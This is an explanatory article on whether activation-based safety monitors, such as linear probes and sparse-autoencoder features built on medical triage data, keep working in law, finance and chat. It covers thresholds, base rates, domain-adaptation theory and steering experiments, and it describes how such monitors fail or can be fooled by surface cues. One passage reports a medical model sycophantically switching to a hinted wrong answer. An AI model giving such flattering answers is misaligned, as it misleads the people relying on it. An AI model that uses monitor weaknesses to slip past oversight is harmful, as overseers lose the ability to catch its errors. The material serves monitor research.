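# Do AI safety monitors built on medical data work in law, finance and general conversation?

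## Monitors that read a model's internal state, and what it means for one to transfer

An internal monitor is a detector that reads the numbers a language model computes while it processes text, and flags signs of risk in them. More familiar safety filters read the text itself. Engineers usually build an internal monitor from labelled examples in one subject area, or domain, but the model it monitors is used in many others. Whether a monitor built on medical data still works in law, finance or ordinary conversation depends a good deal on what "works" means.

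Suppose a hospital runs a triage assistant that suggests how soon patients should see someone, based on the symptoms they describe. It occasionally misses an emergency, so the hospital's engineers add a monitor that flags messages where this may have happened. A law firm uses the same model to answer clients' questions and worries that it will miss an imminent filing deadline. The firm has no labelled examples of its own, so it would like to use the hospital's monitor unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) points out that without such reuse, each new area of harm requires new labels and another round of training.

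### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A single entry rarely means much, but the whole list carries information about the passage, some of which never reaches the model's answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that a detector trained on activations identified hazardous triage cases far better than the model's own replies did.

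The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe. It gives each case a score

w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each entry of x by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. Training consists of finding weights that give high scores to the cases labelled risky and low scores to the rest, and a few hundred labelled cases can be enough. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used 450. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, skip the fitting altogether. They average the activations of a few compliant texts, subtract the average for texts that break a rule, and use the difference as w.

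Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it a case lies. Tsatsos notes that a change in the activation at right angles to w doesn't change the score. This could help or hurt the law firm. Legal text may differ from medical text in many ways that don't affect the score, and those differences wouldn't interfere with the probe. But the legal risk itself may lie along a direction that doesn't affect the score, in which case the probe would miss it.

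Probes are popular because they use activations the model has already computed, so running them takes almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings shaped the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. It estimates that a good probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read each prompt.

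The other route goes through a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network, which rewrites an activation x as a much longer list c with most entries at or near zero, and then rebuilds x from c as closely as it can. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the usual training objective, which is to minimise

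‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises activity in c, and α sets the balance between them. Each entry of c is a feature, which ideally responds to something a person can name, such as fluid in the lungs.

SAE training needs no labels, so a monitor's builder still has to choose which features to watch. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) chose features in two of their three models by comparing medical with non-medical prompts. They kept the features that fired above a cut-off on at least 70% of the medical prompts and on at most 10% of the others, then took the three with the largest average difference. A monitor could raise a flag whenever such features pass the cut-off. But because of how they were chosen, these features respond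 to medical content as such, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues had to train separate probes to find out how urgent a case was. Features chosen this way would presumably not fire on a lease or a loan agreement, however great the risk.

Naming the features also requires judgement. Metzger and colleagues point out that one physician might label a feature that fires on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin" as heart attack, while another might label it unstable angina. They regard SAEs as a tool for auditing a model after the fact, not as sufficient proof that a recommendation is safe.

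### From a score to a flag

The standard measure of a score's quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen risky case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

A working monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises a flag, and a ten-point rise would matter very much there. At a given threshold, recall is the share of risky cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds in a common way, by scoring a collection of harmless prompts and placing the cut-off where only 5% of them, or 1% in a stricter version, score above it. The threshold therefore depends on that collection of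 prompts as much as on the monitor.

A monitor's threshold may also reflect a judgment about which mistakes are worse. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) notes that hospital protocols for stroke and sepsis accept false alarms to avoid missing emergencies. Kramár and colleagues instead weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. A law firm that uses a hospital's threshold also adopts the hospital's tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases.

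How many flags turn out to be genuine depends further on the base rate, the share of cases that are truly risky. The triage data of Basu and colleagues show how far it can move inside one field. Of 200 cases that a physician wrote for the study, 132 contained a hazard; of 200 real messages from patients, 12 did. Suppose some monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on both sets. In whole cases, that gives:

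| | Physician-written cases | Real patient messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards flagged | 119 | 11 |
| Hazards missed | 13 | 1 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 7 | 19 |
| Harmless cases passed | 61 | 169 |

The share of flags that mark real hazards falls from 94% on the written cases to 37% on the real messages, even though the monitor is as good as before. A nurse who checks the flags on the real messages therefore finds nearly two false alarms for every real hazard.

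### What "it transfers" can mean

A monitor transfers if it is trained in a source domain and still performs in a target domain without retraining. People who say a monitor transfers may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

Most published evaluations of internal detectors report AUROC, so they test whether the ranking holds. At the law firm, it holds if questions involving a neglected deadline still tend to score above routine ones. In a similar experiment, Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction on medical data and applied it unchanged to finance, law and messages from chatbot users. The ranking held partly in finance, less well in law and not at all in the chat messages. A good ranking is useful even on its own, because a partner with time to review twenty files a day can start with the highest-scoring ones.

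An automatic alarm also needs its old threshold to keep working, and the threshold can fail even when the monitor still ranks prompts tolerably well. When Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, it caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise found that thresholds set on curated prompts often produced more false alarms than planned on real users' messages. Some thresholds do transfer. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, applied thresholds for detecting omissions from one dataset to another and stayed within its permitted 15% rate of violations in 19 of 20 transfers. However, its thresholds had plenty of slack at the outset, and it still recommends resetting them in a new domain. If the ranking is sound, a firm can reset the false positive rate with a batch of its own harmless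 questions, without first collecting hundreds of unsafe ones.

Transfer can also mean that the score still measures the same thing in the new domain. Early probes for whether a statement is true failed on something as basic as negation, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites the suspicion that they had tracked features that only correlated with truth in their training data. The hospital's probe could likewise be responding to the way frightened people write rather than to urgency. Frightened people write to lawyers too, so the probe might seem to rank legal messages well but miss a calm client who mentions in passing that her claim expires on Friday.

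Sadhu and colleagues built a readout to detect whether a scenario broke a stated rule, and it reached an AUROC of 0.952. When they deleted the rule from every text and fitted the readout again, it reached 0.955. The readout had evidently been responding to scenarios that sound like violations, regardless of the rule.

The last claim is that reading activations still works better than reading the text alone. To test it, researchers train a baseline classifier on only the text of the same cases. Tsatsos used simple counts of words and character sequences. On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), his probes beat this baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second set, not used in training, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. He also summarises *False Sense of Security* (2025), which found that probes for malicious requests relied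 on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Word counts matched the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data. If a medical monitor had the same flaw, a firm using it would be paying for access to activations but getting a filter for medical keywords.

### What changes between a hospital and a law firm

Domain shift is any difference between source and target data that may change a monitor's performance. Moving from medicine to law usually introduces several such differences at once.

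The obvious difference between domains is subject matter, which changes the vocabulary and the facts. These also vary within medicine, though on a smaller scale. The hazards in the triage data of Basu and colleagues fall into 18 categories, including drug interactions, obstetric emergencies and suicide risk. For a monitor trained only on cardiac cases, a message about an overdose is a shift, and a message about a margin call is a larger one.

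The format of a text can change while its subject stays the same. A patient's story may come as a paragraph with four answer options or as a rambling exchange over twenty messages, and a lawyer may ask a one-line question or paste in an entire contract. Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the clinical text identical and only added or removed the multiple-choice instructions. Probes on the case description identified emergencies with an AUROC of at least 0.95 with or without those instructions. The position in the text from which the probes took their activations mattered much more than the format. Probes on the last token before the answer did worse, and in one model they did no better than chance.

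Longer inputs can reduce a monitor's accuracy more. In Kramár and colleagues' study of cyberattacks, a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed about 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks embedded in very long ones. It missed so many of the long ones because a few incriminating sentences barely change the average over hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. One dangerous clause in a long loan agreement would pose the same problem.

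The base rate changes whenever a monitor moves from a curated dataset to daily use. The triage figures above show this for medicine. A bank would see the same change if it trained a monitor on a file full of past violations and then used it on a normal day of customers' questions.

Finally, the concept itself may change, so that the same text should get a different label. This happens even within triage. In 24 of the 60 cases that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, the answer key accepts both "go to emergency" and "see a doctor in 24–48 hours". They counted all 24 as emergencies, for a total of 28, but a stricter hospital could count only four. Sadhu and colleagues built similar examples in finance. In one, a bank applies light checks to a dormant retail account holding $2,500, which is a violation if the limit for retail accounts is $1,000 but not if it is $5,000.

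The gap between triage and law is even wider. A hazard in triage is bodily harm that may follow within hours, while a hazard in law might be the loss of a client's legal right after a missed filing deadline. Changing the threshold of a monitor that detects the first will not make it detect the second. The triage monitor can help in law only if the model represents both hazards as instances of something more general, such as a serious matter that the answer overlooked, and if the probe happened to learn that general representation.

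Format and subject are the two differences most easily confused in studies of transfer. Triage studies tend to use short vignettes, whereas legal work often involves long documents. If a monitor scores well on the vignettes and badly on contracts, the cause may be the subject or the length. A failure caused by subject matter may call for labelled legal cases. To handle length, Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines its token scores so that a short suspicious stretch could stand out. Misses on long attacks fell to 3%, with no long prompts in the training data.

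Confusing subject with format can also make a monitor look better than it is. A probe may score well on legal questions written to the same exam-style template as the medical ones because it responds to something in the template. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs medical and legal cases, each in a short and a long version, and has to compare results when only the subject or only the length changes.

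## What theory predicts when a monitor changes domain

Using a monitor trained in one domain on cases from another is an example of domain adaptation, which researchers studied before today's language models existed. A standard example was a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used on a new user's. The theory identifies the conditions under which a medical monitor would work in law. It can't settle whether a particular monitor will work, and one of the conditions is impossible to check without labelled legal cases.

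### A ceiling on the error

The central result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to any classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, such as a probe with a threshold:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

If the source is medicine and the target is law, the source error is the share of medical cases that the monitor gets wrong, and d is the divergence between the two domains. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, adding medicine and law, that any single classifier of the same type can achieve. For a linear probe, this means any linear probe with any threshold. The full theorem adds a term for estimating d from a limited sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

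The divergence d measures how much the rate of disagreement between two linear probes can change from one domain to another. If two probes disagree on 5% of medical cases and 30% of legal ones, the difference is 25 percentage points, and d is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of probes. Engineers can estimate d without hazard labels by training a classifier to tell medical text from legal text.

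To prove the bound, let h be the monitor and h* the best single classifier. In law, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in law than in medicine. In medicine, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in law is therefore at most its error in medicine, plus ½d, plus the errors of h* in both domains.

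λ is hard to measure because it includes the error of h* in law, and measuring that error requires labelled legal cases. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to measure λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They had good reason to think λ was small in their own experiments on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchenware and clothing, because a classifier that counts words of praise and complaint should do reasonably well on any product. It is much less clear what features a classifier could use to detect both a missed heart attack and a missed filing deadline.

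Later work has not removed the problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says that such bounds inevitably include a term that nobody can estimate, and *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) notes that researchers in practice assume this term is low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the two domains' labelling rules. This distance is easier to interpret, but measuring it still requires knowing how legal cases should be labelled.

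A better training method doesn't solve this problem either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, for any method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, neither a small divergence nor a small λ alone guarantees success. One of its examples places cases along a line. In the law firm's terms, medical cases would sit at the odd-numbered points and all be harmless, while legal cases would sit at the even-numbered points and all be hazards. If the points are close together, the two domains look almost identical and the divergence is tiny, yet a monitor that never raises a flag would make no errors on the medical cases and miss every legal hazard.

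This happens even though a case would have the same label in medicine as in law, a condition called covariate shift that practitioners often rely on. A popular remedy is to give more weight to the medical examples that most resemble legal text. The same paper shows that this can greatly improve results on one task and seriously worsen them on another, even when the available data look the same for both.

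The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so a high value doesn't mean that a monitor will fail. In the Amazon experiments, the estimated divergence between clothing reviews and reviews of books or DVDs was by itself well above ½. The bound was therefore too loose to estimate the error, although errors were higher for more distant products. Monitors that read activations probably have the same problem. If a linear classifier can nearly always tell medical activations from legal ones, ½d is close to 1 and the bound permits any error rate. But many of the differences the classifier uses may have no effect on the hazard score.

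### When a probe learns the wrong cue

An invented example shows how a good medical probe can fail. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, "shared" and "vocabulary". A hazard in any subject raises the shared coordinate by 1 on average. A medical hazard also raises the vocabulary coordinate, which responds to words like "sepsis", by 2. Each coordinate has independent random noise with standard deviation 1. Because the noise is equal, the best linear probe weights each coordinate by how far a hazard moves it, so training on medical data gives weights of (1, 2).

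A medical hazard then raises the score by 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. For bell-shaped scores of equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(gap ÷ (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In medicine this comes to Φ(1.58), or about 0.94.

Now suppose the vocabulary coordinate carries no information about legal hazards. A hazard then raises the probe's score by only 1, but the probe still gives the vocabulary noise double weight, and AUROC falls to about 0.62. A probe trained in law would ignore that coordinate and reach 0.76. The total drop is 0.32, of which 0.18 arises because the legal cases are harder for any probe and only 0.14 because the medical probe has the wrong weights. Comparing the monitor's legal AUROC with its medical AUROC alone would overstate how badly it transfers.

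A legal hazard could also lower the vocabulary coordinate. This might happen if clinical words are common in routine injury claims, while neglected deadlines appear in procedural letters with few such words. If the hazard lowers the coordinate by 1, it changes the medical probe's score by 1 − 2 = −1. AUROC is then about 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

| AUROC in the invented example | Medical probe | Probe trained in that domain | Probe using only the shared coordinate |
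|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Law, vocabulary uninformative | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Law, vocabulary reversed | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Real probes sometimes perform worse than chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports one case with an AUROC of about 0.28. Reversing such a probe's score would make it useful, but the law firm would need labelled cases to find out that the score should be reversed.

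The example also shows how loose the bound can be. In the version where vocabulary is uninformative, assume that half of all cases are hazards and that harmless cases average 0 on both coordinates. With a threshold halfway between the two medical averages, the medical probe misjudges 13% of medical cases and 44% of legal ones. The best single linear probe for both domains has medical and legal error rates that add up to about 0.52. Adding this to the medical probe's 0.13 error on medical cases puts the bound on its legal error at 0.65 or more before the divergence is included, which is already worse than the 0.50 error rate of random guessing.

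Such misleading cues occur in practice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built detectors from SAE features, including one for whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". One of that detector's top eight features was for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. When they changed the language of the test sentences, a detector using only the most relevant feature did slightly better than one using all eight.

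### When the ranking survives and the threshold doesn't

A second invented example shows the possible effects of a failed threshold. A monitor gives harmless medical messages an average score of 0 and hazardous ones an average score of 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Its AUROC is 0.98. The hospital sets the threshold at 1.65, which gives a false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 91%.

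Suppose something about legal writing, such as its formality, adds 1 to every score. AUROC is still 0.98, but 26% of harmless messages now score above 1.65. When 1% of messages are hazardous, this sharply reduces precision, the share of flagged messages that are hazardous. The table shows the results for 10,000 messages, 100 of them hazardous, if legal writing raises or lowers every score by 1.

| | Hazards flagged | False alarms | Precision |
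|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as in medicine | 91 | 490 | 16% |
| Every score 1 higher | 99 | 2,550 | 4% |
| Every score 1 lower | 64 | 40 | 62% |

The firm would quickly notice the rise, since its reviewers would have over four times as many flags to read. The fall is more dangerous because reviewers would see few flags, most of them genuine, and might conclude that the monitor worked better in law than in the hospital, even though it was missing 36 of every 100 hazards.

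Both faults are easy to repair. If scores have risen by 1, moving the threshold to 2.65 restores the original rates. But moving the threshold can't repair the two-coordinate probe, because its weights are wrong. Ben-David and colleagues' bound covers both kinds of failure because it counts wrong decisions.

### The case for shared directions

In the two-coordinate example, the shared coordinate exists by assumption. The main reason to expect something like it in a real model is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". If the step from "harmless" to "hazardous" were likewise the same in every subject, a probe that learned it from medical data could also work in law.

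*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects a good deal of evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, usually most clearly in a model's middle layers. But the strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, is false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that they represent some features as directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

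Lee and colleagues make the claim testable by tying it to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. A feature is linearly represented if some weights W and a constant b predict it from the activations with an average loss below a stated tolerance. Showing that hazards are linearly represented in medical data is not enough to show that a medical monitor will transfer. Hazards could be linearly represented in legal data too, but with different weights, and the medical monitor could then fail in law. Transfer requires the same weights to work in both domains, as does a small λ.

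Even a well-known linear pattern can depend on the test data. The survey cites one set of word vectors that solved 75% of analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. It also cites Merullo and colleagues, who found that linear relations tend to form between things that often appear together in the training data. Such relations formed between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their chief executives. If hazards follow the same pattern, the link between chest pain and heart attacks is more likely to have a clean direction than the link between an unusual legal claim and its filing deadline.

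The most direct support for shared directions comes from research on truthfulness. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but mostly failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. However, a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

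They conclude that general and domain-specific directions both exist, and that a probe trained in one domain may pick up a mixture of the two. The last row of the two-coordinate table shows how this could work. The medical probe scores 0.38 in law, and a probe trained in law would score 0.31 in medicine. The shared coordinate alone gives 0.76 in both domains, but someone who saw only the two cross-domain scores might conclude that the domains had nothing in common.

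Ying and colleagues could also predict which transfers would succeed. For two probes with weights a and b, they calculated

aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ records how the activations vary and covary in the target data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, and it explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets. The ordinary angle between the weights explained only 56%, because it gives equal importance to thousands of coordinates that barely vary. The law firm can't use the better measure in advance, though. One of the two probes has to come from the target domain, so it needs the same missing labels as λ.

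### The case for separate ones

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may not find a general hazard feature, partly because of feature splitting. When researchers train an SAE with a larger dictionary, a single broad feature often becomes several narrow ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which split in a larger dictionary into features for "the" in different branches of mathematics, such as complex analysis. A general hazard feature might likewise split into clinical, legal and financial ones. A monitor that used only the clinical feature would then miss legal hazards, although an engineer could look for the legal feature and add it.

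Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE feature in the small model Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and it also carried the information that the word starts with S. This happens because SAE training penalizes feature activity. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can activate one feature instead of two and still reconstruct the activation perfectly.

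Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a simulation with four features. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered each one exactly. When they made one feature fire only alongside a broader one, the SAE's version of the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was active. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity did not solve it.

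For a monitor, this could mean that a "serious risk" feature activates on most legal questions but not on missed deadlines, because a more specific deadline feature has absorbed it. Such a failure wouldn't show that the model lacks a shared direction. In the "short" example, a linear probe could still read the first letter from the activation. An ordinary probe might therefore transfer where a monitor built on SAE features fails. An early update from Anthropic's interpretability researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread left open whether SAE features are the model's own units or just a useful abstraction.

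A different argument is that a monitor may fail in a new domain because models store different types of knowledge in different neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reviews studies of these neurons. In one, suppressing certain neurons stopped a model from expressing particular facts. Another traced different types of knowledge, such as commonsense and linguistic knowledge, to different groups of neurons. If the signs of a fabricated answer also depend on the type of knowledge involved, a detector trained on invented drug interactions would read the wrong neurons when checking for invented court rulings. The argument seems stronger for fabricated answers, which depend on what the model knows, than for hazards that a user's message describes plainly.

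### Telling the two apart

If a medical probe fails in law, the two domains may still share a direction that the probe didn't find. A probe trained on both domains can also work in both when they share no direction. Suppose that medical hazards move only a medical coordinate, by 2, and legal hazards move only a legal one, also by 2, with the same noise as before. A medical probe then scores 0.92 in medicine and 0.5 in law, while a probe that weights both coordinates equally scores 0.84 in each. Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that their general directions are sums of domain-specific ones.

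A better test is to train on two domains and try the probe in a third.

| | Medical probe in law | Probe trained on medicine and law, in both | The same probe in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | Works, if training found it | Works | Works |
| Separate directions | Near chance | Works, with some loss | Near chance |
| A mixture | Varies, and can fall below chance | Works | Works in part |

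Some evidence comes from probes for truthfulness. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and others in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while training on more than 40 varied datasets produced probes that stayed accurate across tasks. Medical data, however varied, cover only one of the domains such a mixture would need.

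## Medical monitors tested on medical data

Internal monitors can score very well on medical data. In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, a linear probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's own answers caught only 45% of the hazards. Both numbers need some correction, and the corrections are relevant to whether the same probe could work in law.

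### A probe that outperformed its model

The study used 400 messages, 144 of which contained a hazard. One physician wrote half of the messages, and the other half came from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled each message independently and settled disagreements by consensus. Basu and colleagues gave the messages to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and asked it to identify any hazard and recommend what to do.

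To build the probe, they averaged the model's activations over all the input tokens and fitted the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no labels. They trained on four fifths of the messages and tested on the rest, rotating until every message had been tested. They repeated this at each of the model's 28 layers. Layer 23 gave the best result, 0.982, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.968 to 0.993.

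The probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, and the model had a recall of 45.1%. The paper describes the difference as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but subtracting a recall from an AUROC doesn't mean much. Accuracy can be compared directly. The probe classified 96% of messages correctly, and the model answered correctly for 70%. This 26-point gap is still wide, but it is only about half the reported one.

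Some of the remaining gap comes from the way Basu and colleagues scored the answers. Their program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and counted the hazard as missed if it found none. The prompt told the model that a care coordinator had passed the message on, and the model often replied in the third person, with advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't recognise as a warning. With a refined program, the model's recall rose from 45% to 73%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39.

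### How much of the 0.982 is about hazards

The probe's score may be inflated because a message's source strongly predicts its label. Hazards made up 66% of the physician-written messages but only 6% of the real ones.

Imagine a classifier that can't read the messages but knows where each one came from. It gives physician-written messages a score of 1 and real ones a score of 0. Since 132 of the 144 hazards and 68 of the 256 harmless messages are physician-written, its AUROC is

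(1 + 132/144 − 68/256) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83

To see why, take every possible pair of one hazard and one harmless message, and count each tie as half a correct ranking.

| Hazard | Harmless message | Share of all pairs | Ranking by source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | Real | 67.3% | Correct |
| Physician-written | Physician-written | 24.3% | Tie |
| Real | Real | 6.1% | Tie |
| Real | Physician-written | 2.2% | Wrong |

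The probe could easily have learned to detect the source of a text, because a physician composing a test case writes differently from a patient contacting a clinic. Averaging over the whole text preserves those differences in style.

Still, the source can't explain the entire result. With an AUROC of 0.982, the probe ranked about 660 of the 36,864 pairs wrongly. Even if all of those errors involved two physician-written messages, the probe would have ranked about 92% of such pairs correctly, so it must have learned something that separates hazards from harmless messages by the same author.

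The same reasoning gives a much weaker guarantee for real messages, the kind a hospital would monitor. Only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages. If all the errors fell in those pairs, the AUROC on real messages would be about 0.70, and at the lower end of the confidence interval it could be no better than guessing. These estimates treat the test scores from all five rounds as one ranking. Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's AUROC separately for the two sources. Doing so would show how well the probe ranks real messages, though only roughly, because there are just 12 real hazards.

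They also don't compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words. Their results for individual layers suggest that such a classifier might do well. The AUROC is already 0.964 at layer 0, the earliest they list, and its lowest value is 0.954, at layer 3. At layer 0 the model has barely begun to relate the words to one another, so an average of its activations is probably not much more than a summary of which words appear. Later layers improve on layer 0 by less than 0.02.

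A probe that mostly detects words like "overdose" could still be useful in a hospital but would catch very little in a law firm.

### Flagging an error or correcting it

Basu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether engineers could use the hazard information in a model's activations to correct its answers. They tried four methods of steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs.

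One method used a different model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which passes its computations through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. An engineer can set the value of each concept by hand. The other three methods used Qwen. One involved training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and setting the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in hazards that the model had caught. The remaining two, activation patching and the "truthfulness separator vector", both subtract the average activation for missed hazards from the average for caught ones, then add a multiple of that difference to the activation at the last token.

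The table gives the best result for each method, with random concepts as a comparison for Steerling-8B.

| Steering method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

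Changing hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. Activation patching and the separator vector are almost the same technique, applied at layers 22 and 23, so their similar results are not surprising. At a lower strength, each lost as many hazards as it corrected. The separator vector's best result was not compared with a random direction because the planned computing time ran out. At half the strength used for that result, the vector gained a net 10 hazards while a random direction lost 6, so the vector's direction probably carries some useful information. These counts cover only hazards, so a model steered to recommend urgent care for everyone would get a perfect score.

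The scoring problem affects steering too. If the refined program is right, about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards already had adequate answers. Basu and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't bias their estimates, because it applies equally to steered and unsteered answers. But when they built the steering directions, they also used the original scores to decide which hazards counted as caught, so those directions may partly represent the difference between telling a patient to call a doctor and telling a coordinator to call one.

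Changing 20 features in the triage SAE had no effect, even when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. They suggest that later layers compensated, but the SAE itself may be the reason. They trained it on 62,662 activations from the same 400 messages, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, trained SAEs half that size on about 410 million tokens of hospital notes. The triage SAE had 1,455 active features on an average token, compared with 64 in Mu and Chen's, so changing 20 may have been too small a change to have an effect.

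The choice of features is also doubtful. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but a feature that responds to the physician's writing style would pass the same statistical test. Both SAEs were trained only on medical text, so they are unlikely to have a feature for a filing deadline.

Steering has also had limited success against sycophancy. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026), in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, gave Google's medical model MedGemma-27B 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They asked each question with and without a sentence telling the model that most of its colleagues believed a particular wrong answer. In 135 cases, the model answered correctly without the sentence but gave the suggested wrong answer when it was included.

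Suppressing the individual features most changed by the hint corrected none of these 135 answers. Subtracting the average difference between hinted and unhinted activations at layer 29 corrected 21.9% of them, and the model kept 91.2% of its correct answers to questions without a hint. When Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz sorted the questions into two clusters and used a separate direction for each, they corrected 29.2%, but the model kept only 73% of its correct answers. They consider that loss a serious barrier to clinical use.

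They say single features fail because the model spreads the bias over many features, which change from layer to layer. The overall direction stays similar from layer 26 to layer 35, yet the 100 most affected features at layers 26 and 27 overlap by only 33%. This overlap is hard to interpret if the features come from SAEs. As Metzger and colleagues note, researchers have to train a separate SAE for each layer, and there is no reason for feature 500 in one to match feature 500 in the next.

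A sycophancy detector would need a different direction from the one used here, because hinted and unhinted prompts differ in the hint itself as well as in the model's reaction to it. A monitor built on that difference might flag every hint, including those the model ignored. To find the harmful cases, it should learn to distinguish hints the model followed from hints it resisted. Such a monitor might be more likely to work in law than a triage probe, since a lawyer might also mention colleagues' opinions in much the same words. But Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz analysed only one of the seven kinds of misleading hint in their dataset, so even its transfer between kinds of medical hint is unknown.

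Because steering achieved so little, Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent safety monitor that flags likely errors for a person to review. A false alarm then takes up some of a reviewer's time, whereas bad steering can spoil a correct answer. The simplest version would flag a message when the probe detects a hazard and the model's reply recommends no action. It would also need a reliable way to determine whether a reply recommends action. With the original scoring program, it could have sent about 40 adequately answered messages to a nurse.

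A monitor could instead predict the model's failure directly from its activations. The separator vector distinguished caught from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, well below the hazard probe's 0.982. The 0.814 figure is probably too high, because Basu and colleagues appear to have measured it on the same 144 hazards they used to define the vector.

### Where in the text the monitor reads

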